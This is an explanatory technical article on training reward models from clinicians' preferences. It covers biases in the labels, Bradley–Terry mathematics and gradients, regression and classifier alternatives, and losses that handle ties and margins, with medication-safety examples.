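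Time pressure makes the second possibility more likely. Clinicians made half of MedArena's choices in 55 seconds or less. Two answers of typical length total around 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Only about one choice in ten took that long, so most clinicians must have skimmed. Skimming may be enough to find the recommended drug under a bold heading, but it is a poor way to find a wrong dose in the middle of a paragraph.

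### Asking a narrower question

A developer who wants accuracy labels could ask clinicians which answer is more accurate instead of which is better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to questions from their own specialties. In 1,156 comparisons, the physicians separately judged accuracy, completeness, clinical usefulness, source quality and ease of checking.

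The researchers split the results by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter than its rival. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

| System | Accuracy, longer answer | Accuracy, shorter answer | Completeness, longer answer | Completeness, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |
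| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |

Longer answers can be expected to seem more complete, but every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, by 19 to 32 points. The longer answers may have been more accurate, which the study can't rule out because it had no independent check of the facts. If they weren't, asking about accuracy reduces the influence of length but doesn't remove it.

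OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, did best overall, but its maker emailed the survey, paid the participants and supplied the questions from its own users. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company's involvement is a reason for caution about OpenEvidence's win, but less so about the effect of length, which appears for all four systems.

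Narrower questions can also produce more consistent answers. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared replies to people seeking therapy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no more than chance, 1 means complete agreement), was 0.184 on which reply was safer and 0.048 on which was better overall. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one side wins most of the comparisons, as happened here, but a simpler measure gave the same order. Excluding ties, an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on safety and 65.5% on overall preference.

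Physicians agree even more often when they judge one answer at a time. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians marked answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.612. In ClinAlign, two physicians choosing between answers agreed about 70% of the time. The German task was probably easier, because some of the models were small and gave mostly wrong answers. Higher agreement isn't automatic, since the clinicians in MOOVE agreed less about accuracy than about safety.

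### Errors that nobody notices

An error can influence a clinician's choice only if the clinician sees it. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors (*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately.

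Separate ratings don't solve this problem. A clinician who misses the ibuprofen in answer B will choose B and also rate it as harmless, so the pair will count as agreement between preference and safety. The contradiction rates in MOOVE measure only whether clinicians act on the dangers they recognise.

Seeing two answers side by side may help clinicians catch errors. Biro's physicians had a single draft, whereas a clinician who read "avoid ibuprofen" in one answer and "400 mg of ibuprofen" in the other would have a reason to check. A comparison can also expose an omission, but only if the other answer contains the missing advice. When both leave it out, nothing on the page draws attention to the gap. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, observes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise something that isn't there. If most severe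 errors are omissions, as in the NOHARM cases, many of the most dangerous answers will be of the kind clinicians are least likely to reject.

Physicians who look for missing content often disagree about it. In the HealthBench judgements that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply included the necessary requests for context (30.0% of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). They disagreed least often about how uncertainty was expressed (19.2%).

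Correctness is therefore the quality that a clinician's choice reflects most reliably, provided that the answers conflict on a fact the clinician knows and has had time to check, as they do for a pharmacist comparing A with B. Choices also reflect safety well when the danger comes from a visible factual error. They reflect it poorly when the danger comes from missing advice, and not at all when both answers are equally dangerous.

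Clarity probably decides many pairs that are otherwise equal, though it is hard to separate from length and formatting. MOOVE and MedArena recorded only what was clear to clinicians. A developer who wants the reward model to prefer answer A to answer C would need to collect labels from patients or ask clinicians which answer the patient is more likely to understand.

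## Bradley-Terry training: from a choice to a score

A reward model has to score one answer at a time, but its training data records which of two answers a labeller, such as a clinician, preferred. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a hidden score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Training finds scores that make the recorded choices likely.

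### The chance that one answer wins

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets the model out for players in a tournament. Player $i$ has a strength $w_i$ above zero and beats player $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, so a player twice as strong as a rival wins two matches in three. In a reward model, the answers are the players and each comparison by a labeller is a match. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers take the strength of an answer to be $e^{r(q,a)}$, where $r(q,a)$ is its score. The chance that answer $a_1$ beats answer $a_2$ is then

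$$P(a_1 \succ a_2) = \frac{e^{r(q,a_1)}}{e^{r(q,a_1)}+e^{r(q,a_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the warfarin patient, giving A 1.2 and B 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62.

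The outcome is uncertain even though both scores are fixed. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain this uncertainty by assuming that each labeller misjudges both answers by some amount and picks the one that seems better. If the difference between the two misjudgements follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the result is the formula above. A normal distribution gives a slightly different formula, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

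### The loss and its gradient

Training searches for scores that give the recorded choices the highest possible probability. If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ pairs. Statisticians call this the likelihood:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(q_i,a_i^+)-r(q_i,a_i^-)\big)$$

Multiplying tens of thousands of numbers below 1 gives a result too small for a computer to represent. Developers therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse its sign so that lower is better. Each pair then contributes a loss of

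$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(q,a^+)-r(q,a^-)$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also writes the loss as $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which is the same quantity, and both forms are common in research papers.

The table shows the loss for the warfarin pair when the labeller has accepted A and rejected B.

| Scores before the update | Gap $\Delta$ | Predicted chance of A | Loss | Weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ |
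|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A has 1.2, B has 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A and B are equal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B leads by 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column comes from the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(q,a^+)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(q,a^-)} = 1-\sigma(\Delta)$$

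Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the score of A up and the score of B down with equal force. The weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the model had assigned to the labeller choosing B instead of A. The pair has almost no effect when A already leads by 3, and about 15 times as much when B leads by 1.

The weight on a pair's gradient is 0.5 when the two scores are tied and approaches 1 when the model badly misorders the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, states that the gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores, but this is true only among pairs in the right order.

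This means a wrong label can outweigh many correct ones. Suppose that A leads by 3 and a clinician who has missed the ibuprofen accepts B. That label has a weight of 0.95, while each correct label for the same pair has a weight of 0.05, so the wrong label cancels about 20 correct ones. If many people label the same pair, their updates cancel out when the predicted probability that A is accepted equals the share of people who accept it. The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds that A is accepted, which is about 2.9 if 95% accept A and 0.4 if 60% do.

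### The network

Training usually starts with a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text. The model splits the question and answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called a representation, for each token. In most language models, a token's representation can depend only on that token and the text before it, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole question and answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the end-of-sequence token, a marker that closes the text, as the usual choice for computing the score.

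A language model normally turns this representation into a probability for each possible next token. For a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the representation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$r(q,a) = \mathbf{w}\cdot h(q,a) + b$$

For each preference pair, the program runs the network on the question with the accepted answer, then on the question with the rejected answer, using the same weights. It calculates the loss from the difference between the two scores and updates the head and the language model together. Each run includes only one of the answers, so the network can't detect that they contradict each other, as a clinician might. After training, scoring a new answer takes a single run.

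The form of the scalar head also affects how much the model learns from each pair. For the head's weights, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} L = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(h(q,a^+)-h(q,a^-)\big)$$

so its size depends on the distance between the two representations as well as on the prediction error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that this distance also limits the gradient for the rest of the network. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradients were still larger for pairs whose representations were further apart.

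That is a concern in medicine, where a single wrong number can make an answer dangerous. Two versions of answer A that differ only in whether they allow "four tablets" or "forty tablets" a day could have almost the same representation. The pair would then have little effect on the model, even if the scores were in the wrong order. A pair such as A and B, which differ in length, layout and tone, would have a much larger effect.

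Xie and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the average distance between representations and dividing it by that pair's distance. They tested this on two language models of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, using two general datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, which often differ by one decisive mistake, rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points. Average accuracy across all categories rose by only 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the change on safety pairs ranged from −1.1 to +2.5 points. The gain on subtle errors is encouraging for medical use, but the models were small and the experiments were not about medicine.

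### Learning from answers that meet only one rival

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, can rank models because each one appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one pair, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores requires at least on the order of $N \log N$.

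A reward model can still learn because it estimates one set of weights shared by all the answers, rather than a separate score for each. Statisticians had a simple version by 1973, when Springall let a competitor's strength depend on a weighted sum of its measured features. Fitting such a model amounts to logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on the differences between two competitors' features.

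A simplified representation might have only two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer recommends an NSAID to someone on a blood thinner and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the answer has headings and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of −2 and +0.5, answer A scores 0 and answer B scores −1.5, which gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The first weight could have come from hundreds of pairs about naproxen, aspirin and other blood thinners, none of which contained this question. It would also apply to an answer that no labeller has seen.

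The same sharing can lead a model to favour headings for their own sake. If every accepted answer in the training pairs has headings and also gives better advice, a large weight on either feature fits the labels equally well. Real representations have thousands of numbers without such clear meanings, so a developer can't simply look up which feature received the large weight.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained in this way recovers the differences between the true scores. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the representation is fixed and contains whatever the true score depends on. If "four tablets" and "forty tablets" had the same fixed representation, the network would give them the same score however many comparisons it was trained on. Developers usually train the language model as well, so the representation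 changes during training.

The proof also helps in deciding which pairs to collect. An error in a predicted probability $p$ causes an error roughly $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the score gap. The factor is 4 when the answers are evenly matched and 21 when one has a 95% chance of winning. Lopsided pairs therefore show which answer is better, but give little information about how much better. Close pairs are better for measuring the gap, although labellers get more of them wrong.

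### A current recipe

The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained at Nvidia in 2025 is a useful example because they published its settings. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two public datasets provided 46,000 of the 82,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues generated further pairs in which the rejected answer came from the stronger of two language models and the accepted answer from the weaker one, so that the reward model couldn't succeed just by favouring the stronger model's writing. They got bad answers from the stronger model by giving it a slightly off-topic version of the question. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers did not work.

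The table compares their settings with those for Command A, a Cohere language model whose reward model was trained in two stages. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights.

| | Nemotron-Cascade | Command A, first stage | Command A, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 82,000 pairs | About 4 million, lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 | 16 |
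| Highest learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 256 pairs in a batch, one pass through 82,000 pairs updates the Nvidia model about 320 times. The 7,034 medical pairs in ClinAlign would allow 27 updates. According to *Command A* (2025), other reward models relabelled the examples for the first stage, while many of the labels for the second came from human preferences. A medical developer could use the same order, training on general pairs first and the scarce physician-labelled pairs last.

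The choice of language model also matters. Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality, which would favour answer B. A newer model built to reason at length before answering scored 46.4%, worse than guessing, but reached 91.7% when the team switched off its reasoning mode.

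Developers usually train for only one epoch, or one pass over the data. Wang and colleagues tried longer schedules and found that one epoch worked best. *Command A* reports that reward models tend to memorise their training data, so performance collapses in a second epoch.

The loss function helps to explain why. During the first pass, every pair is new to the model, so it can lower the loss only by learning something that carries over from other pairs. On the second pass, it can lower the loss by recognising the text. The loss for a single pair also never reaches zero, and even widening the gap from 3 to 6 reduces it. The model can therefore become nearly certain about a memorised pair even if the label was a close call. Many of the ClinAlign labels, for example, rest on two votes to one. Such a vote corresponds to a gap of 0.69, but when a model is trained on the majority label, the loss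 keeps falling as the gap widens beyond that.

Default settings can work against this. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a popular training library, lists defaults of three passes and a limit of 1,024 tokens for a question and answer together. The program removes any pair that exceeds the limit. At roughly four characters per token, the median preferred answer in MedArena would exceed it even without the question. A developer who kept that default could lose more than half of such pairs, and the remaining ones would have unusually short answers.

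### What a score of 2 means

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Answers A and B could have scores of 1.2 and 0.7, 11.2 and 10.7, or −8.8 and −9.3. In all three cases, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 62%, and the scores fit the labels equally well. The constant $b$ in the scalar head cancels out for the same reason, so training on pairs leaves it at its initial value.

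The constant can also differ from one question to the next, because each pair compares two answers to the same question. A reward model might score answer A at 2 and an excellent answer about eczema at −1, and no comparison in the training data would contradict those scores. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean "good", and a hospital that released every answer scoring above 2 would be using an arbitrary cutoff.

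The missing scale does not affect best-of-N selection, which compares answers to one question, or reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score for each question. Wang and colleagues had to allow for it when they penalised answers that mixed languages. They gave such answers the lowest score in the batch minus 10, rather than a fixed penalty score.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores is meaningful, because doubling it changes the predicted probabilities. It measures how consistently labellers choose one answer, not how much harm the other would do. If 95% of labellers prefer a plainly worded answer to a dense one, the gap is about 2.9. If only 60% choose a safe answer over one that recommends a fatal dose, because the rest miss the error, the gap is about 0.4.

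Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different questions, which would put all the scores on one scale. They also argue that such answers tend to differ more in quality, so labellers should make fewer mistakes. But a clinician may struggle to decide whether an answer about warfarin is better than one about eczema. In their calculation, Sun and colleagues assume that this is no harder than comparing two answers to the same question that differ as much in quality.

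Many developers centre the scores so that they average zero. The simplest method is to subtract the average score over a set of answers after training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) instead centred the rewards repeatedly during training. It also rescaled them to a standard deviation of 0.05 because reinforcement learning was very sensitive to their size.

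Another method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{centred}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda\,\big(r(q,a^+)+r(q,a^-)\big)^2$$

Hugging Face recommends a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.01 and credits the penalty to a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. For scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.01 × (1.2 + 0.7)², or about 0.04. For 11.2 and 10.7, it is 4.8, ten times the main loss. For 0.25 and −0.25, which are also 0.5 apart, it is zero.

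Even with centring, a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. If both answers in a pair wrongly recommend ibuprofen, the penalty pulls their average towards zero, and the less bad one ends up with a positive score. The benefit of centring is mainly numerical. The penalty is off by default in Hugging Face's library, and *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested coefficients up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its standard recipe.

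### Medical cases that break the assumptions

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer to a question has one true score. Answer A might deserve a high score for most people on warfarin but a low one for a patient with severe liver disease, and the headache question could come from either. The reward model learns a compromise between these scores that depends on which patient the labellers had in mind. It also learns a compromise when groups of labellers have different values.

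The standard formula also has no place for ties. A pharmacist may find answers A and C equally good, and on Chatbot Arena 31% of the votes in one public dataset were ties. Statisticians extended the model to cover ties in 1967 and 1970, but reward-model developers tend to use simpler remedies. Wang and colleagues removed the tied pairs from one of their datasets, which reduced it from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. The Command A team kept some ties and replaced the usual label with a target probability $t$:

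$$L_t = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

They set $t$ to 0.5 for ties they trusted, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. For their most reliable preferences they used 0.999 instead of 1, so the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 6.9 and no longer keeps falling as the gap widens. Other labels in the same dataset reflected how strongly people preferred an answer.

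Scores also have to put answers in a consistent order, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. A careful labeller can break this rule by weighing several qualities at once. Suppose the warfarin patient could receive three new answers. X is an accurate but dense extract from a drug reference. Y tells the patient to take nothing before speaking to a pharmacist, but gives a wrong explanation. Z is friendly and mostly right, but omits the warnings.

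| Answer | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Z | Middle | Worst | Best |

A labeller who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. These choices form a loop, so no three scores can reproduce them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test, which is to add up the log-odds of the choices around each loop. Scores can reproduce the choices only if every total is zero. If the labeller makes each of the three choices above two times in three, the total is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives X, Y and Z equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either choice for every pair.

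The Bradley–Terry assumption most likely to cause harm in medicine is that labellers' uncertainty depends only on the gap in quality between two answers. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Labellers might split 55 to 45 between two wordings of the same safe advice, and also between a safe answer and one with a tenfold overdose in the middle of a long paragraph. The model gives both pairs a score gap of 0.2. Labellers could plausibly miss the overdose, since most of the physicians in Biro's study failed to deal with the planted errors.

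More labels of the same kind would measure the 55–45 split more precisely, but nobody could tell from the split whether the difference in quality was small or just hard to see. Xing also shows that halving labellers' attention to a difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better. Giving clinicians more time, or a tool that highlights doses, could therefore help more than recruiting additional clinicians who only skim the answers.

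Uneven attention can put the scores in the wrong order even when most labellers choose the better answer in each pair. In an example adapted from Xing, labellers prefer the best of three answers to each of the other two only 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to see. They prefer the middling answer to the worst one 88% of the time, because that difference is obvious. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the best answer 0.98, the middling answer 1.11 and the worst answer 0. The middling answer scores highest because it beats the worst one much more often than the best answer does.

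To check whether real votes show such inconsistencies, Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models, leaving out ties. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The votes therefore don't quite fit any single set of scores, but the misfit is small. After allowing for chance, it amounts to about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas a choice between two answers can carry up to one bit.

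The votes came from many people and covered many questions, and Xing notes that pooling them can create loops even when every voter is attentive. The analysis also scores whole language models rather than individual answers. Averaging over thousands of everyday questions could hide the rare comparison in which almost everyone overlooks a dangerous dose.

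## Regression on labels and ratings, and how it compares

Regression trains a reward model to predict a target number for each answer separately. The target may be 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, or it may be a person's rating. In some experiments, regression beats Bradley–Terry training by a wide margin, but the widest margins come from models trained on ratings, which contain information that preference pairs lack.

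### Three methods called regression

The term "regression" is confusing because *From Approximation to Emergence* describes Bradley–Terry training as "logistic regression on reward differences". Three other methods are also called regression, and they need different training labels.

Regression on labels uses only the labeller's choice. If the model's output for an answer is $f(q,a)$, the loss for a pair is

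$$L_{\text{label}} = \big(f(q,a^+)-1\big)^2 + f(q,a^-)^2$$

Many developers replace the squared error with a classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer belongs to the accepted group:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(q,a^+)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(s(q,a^-))\big)$$

Here $s(q,a)$ is the log odds that the answer was accepted, and the developer uses it as the reward.

Regression on ratings needs a person to grade each answer, for instance from 0 to 4. The model predicts the grade $y$, with a loss of $(f(q,a)-y)^2$.

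Regression on the gap fits the difference between two scores, $\Delta$, to a target $g$, with a loss of $(\Delta-g)^2$. Rosset and colleagues took their targets from the ratio of votes on Stack Exchange. A developer who knows only which answer won has to use the same target for every pair. If that target is 1 and 95% of labellers choose answer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.9. If 60% choose it, the best gap is 0.2. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, so these scores have no fixed zero either.

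The table shows what each method would use when a labeller prefers answer A to answer B for the warfarin patient.

| Method | What the labeller supplies | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A choice | None, but A should score higher |
| Regression on labels | A choice | 1 for A and 0 for B |
| Regression on ratings | A grade for each answer | For example, 4 for A and 0 for B |
| Regression on the gap | A choice and its strength | For example, A ahead by 3 |

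Other losses are possible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

### What a 0-or-1 label measures

Suppose that labellers compare one answer with many others. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the answer's labels, which is the share of comparisons it won. The classifier's loss leads to the same share. Sun and colleagues call this the marginal probability of winning, as opposed to the probability of beating a particular rival. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it is

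$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma\big(r(q,a)-r(q,b)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over the opponents $b$ that the answer happened to meet. A high value can therefore mean that the answer is good or that its opponents were weak.

Suppose two more answers, D and E, have true scores of 1 and 0. D is compared only with excellent answers, and E only with poor ones.

| Answer | True score | Score of every opponent | Comparisons won | Classifier's score |
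|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 3 | 12% | −2 |
| E | 0 | −2 | 88% | +2 |

D is the better answer and would win 73% of direct comparisons with E, but regression on labels ranks E higher, scoring it 0.88 and D 0.12.

Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee the right order here either. The labels show only that D is 2 below its opponents and E is 2 above its own, so the predicted order of D and E depends on other pairs with similar features. But no scores give a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the true ones, and informative pairs from elsewhere will move the model towards them. Under regression on labels, the true order fits the data badly, and more comparisons of the same kind only reinforce the wrong order.

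A medical dataset could easily contain this pattern if its pairs came from several sources. A developer might pair a strong model's answers with answers by physicians, and a weak model's answers with copies of them that have planted errors. The strong model's answers would lose many comparisons, while the weak model's would win nearly all of theirs. Regression on labels could then learn to reward the weak model's style.

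Pairs of bad answers cause a different problem. When both answers recommend ibuprofen, the less bad one still gets a target of 1, the same target answer A gets when it beats answer B. If answer A loses to a slightly better answer, it gets a target of 0. Bradley–Terry training raises the less bad answer's score only relative to the other answer's, but a regression output of 0.9 looks like an absolute grade, even for an answer that recommends ibuprofen.

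### When the opponents don't matter

D and E come out in the right order if both face opponents from the same pool, because a higher true score raises an answer's chance of winning against every opponent and therefore raises its average. If half of the opponents score 3 and half score −2, D wins 54% of its comparisons and E wins 46%. D is still ahead, although the difference in log odds is only 0.29, compared with a true gap of 1. Developers get a shared pool for each question if they generate all the answers with a single policy and pair them at random.

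Sun and colleagues connect the classifier's score to the Bradley–Terry score with an inequality:

$$s(q,a) \ge r(q,a) - C, \qquad C = \log \mathbb{E}_b\big[e^{r(q,b)}\big]$$

They treat $C$ as a constant, which is correct only if all answers are compared against the same pool. In the example, $C$ is 3 for D and −2 for E. Subtracting these from the true scores gives exactly −2 and +2, so the difference in opponents accounts for the whole reversal.

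Labels that don't depend on a competing answer avoid both problems. If an answer key marks all sixteen answers to a dosage calculation as right, each gets a 1. Planting errors in answers also produces such labels, if someone has checked that the original answers are sound. Regression on these labels estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so a cutoff of 0.9 has a clear meaning.

The faults also matter less when comparing answers to the same question than when comparing answers to different questions. The two targets in a pair always average 0.5, whether both answers are excellent or both are dangerous. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares only answers to the same question.

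### Ranking needs only the right order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work, argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict probabilities accurately. It needs order consistency, meaning that its scores $\hat r$ put any two answers in the same order as the true scores $r$:

$$\big(\hat r(q_1,a_1)-\hat r(q_2,a_2)\big)\big(r(q_1,a_1)-r(q_2,a_2)\big) > 0$$

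Applying a strictly increasing function to the true scores keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-N selection still picks the same answer. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score is more sensitive, because it also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 2 and 5. The middle answer is below the average of 2.33, so training makes it less likely. The logistic function turns the scores into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99. The middle answer is now above the average of 0.79, so training makes it more likely.

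A Bradley–Terry model that gives A a 62% chance of beating B must give B a 38% chance of beating A. A classifier has no such constraint because it classifies each answer separately. But if it classifies both answers in a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly. The share of misordered pairs therefore can't exceed the sum of its error rates on accepted and rejected answers. If each error rate is 10%, at most 20% of pairs are misordered. Because the training examples don't have to come in pairs, a developer can also use almost any standard classification program.

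Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but the conditions are demanding. For instance, if the model matches 99.75% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders just under 75% of pairs correctly. The physicians in ClinAlign disagreed far too often to meet these conditions, so the theorem offers little reassurance about medical labels.

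### Testing the classifier with simulated annotators

The main evidence for the classifier is a set of more than 12,000 training runs by Sun and colleagues. They used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two general datasets from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each question, a language model generated two answers, and an existing reward model chose between them in place of a human. The researchers added random errors to these choices, mostly on close pairs, so that 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong.

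They then trained small networks on fixed representations of the text, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and some as classifiers. They also tried LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. Each model chose what it rated the best of 500 new answers, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored that choice.

The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley–Terry training did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test with 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers did better at every size.

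Medical labels could fall on either side of that 10% threshold. If physicians err independently and equally often on every pair, the 70% agreement in ClinAlign implies that each is wrong about 18% of the time and a majority of three about 9%. A team with one physician per pair would then do better with a classifier, while a team with three would be close to the point where the methods are equal. Real physicians tend to miss the same hidden errors, so the majority is probably wrong more than 9% of the time.

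The set-up also favoured the classifier. Both answers to a question came from the same language model, so they faced the same pool of opponents and the reversal of D and E could not arise. The results don't show how well a classifier would work on pairs from mixed sources. The set-up also kept the representations fixed, whereas most developers of reward models train the whole language model.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with pairs of answers to different questions, which they had recommended on theoretical grounds. These pairs produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to each question were similar in quality. They should particularly help a classifier, because each answer's opponents come from the whole dataset, so a label of 1 means roughly the same thing for every question. The simulated annotator could easily compare answers to different questions,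 but a clinician might find this difficult.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

A fair comparison between regression on ratings and training on pairwise preferences needs both kinds of label for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a dataset from Nvidia, covering general questions, not medicine. Annotators hired through Scale AI rated both answers to each question on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

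Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements, discarded the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and discarded another 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, almost as many as ClinAlign has.

Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness grades and the strength of preference. But in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators consistently preferred one. Comparisons can therefore separate answers that get the same grade on a five-point scale, while ratings show whether both are good or both are bad.

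The strength of preference was a number $m$ from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The researchers tried two ways of adding it to the Bradley–Terry loss. The margin loss, which Meta's Llama 2 team introduced in 2023, subtracts it from the gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

Their own scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by it:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

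One "much better" pair then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The table gives the loss in several cases.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Strength $m$ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores is too small. The margin loss is as high there as in the fourth row, where the model ranks the answers incorrectly. The scaled loss is below 1 for every correct ranking in the table and is highest for the worst mistake.

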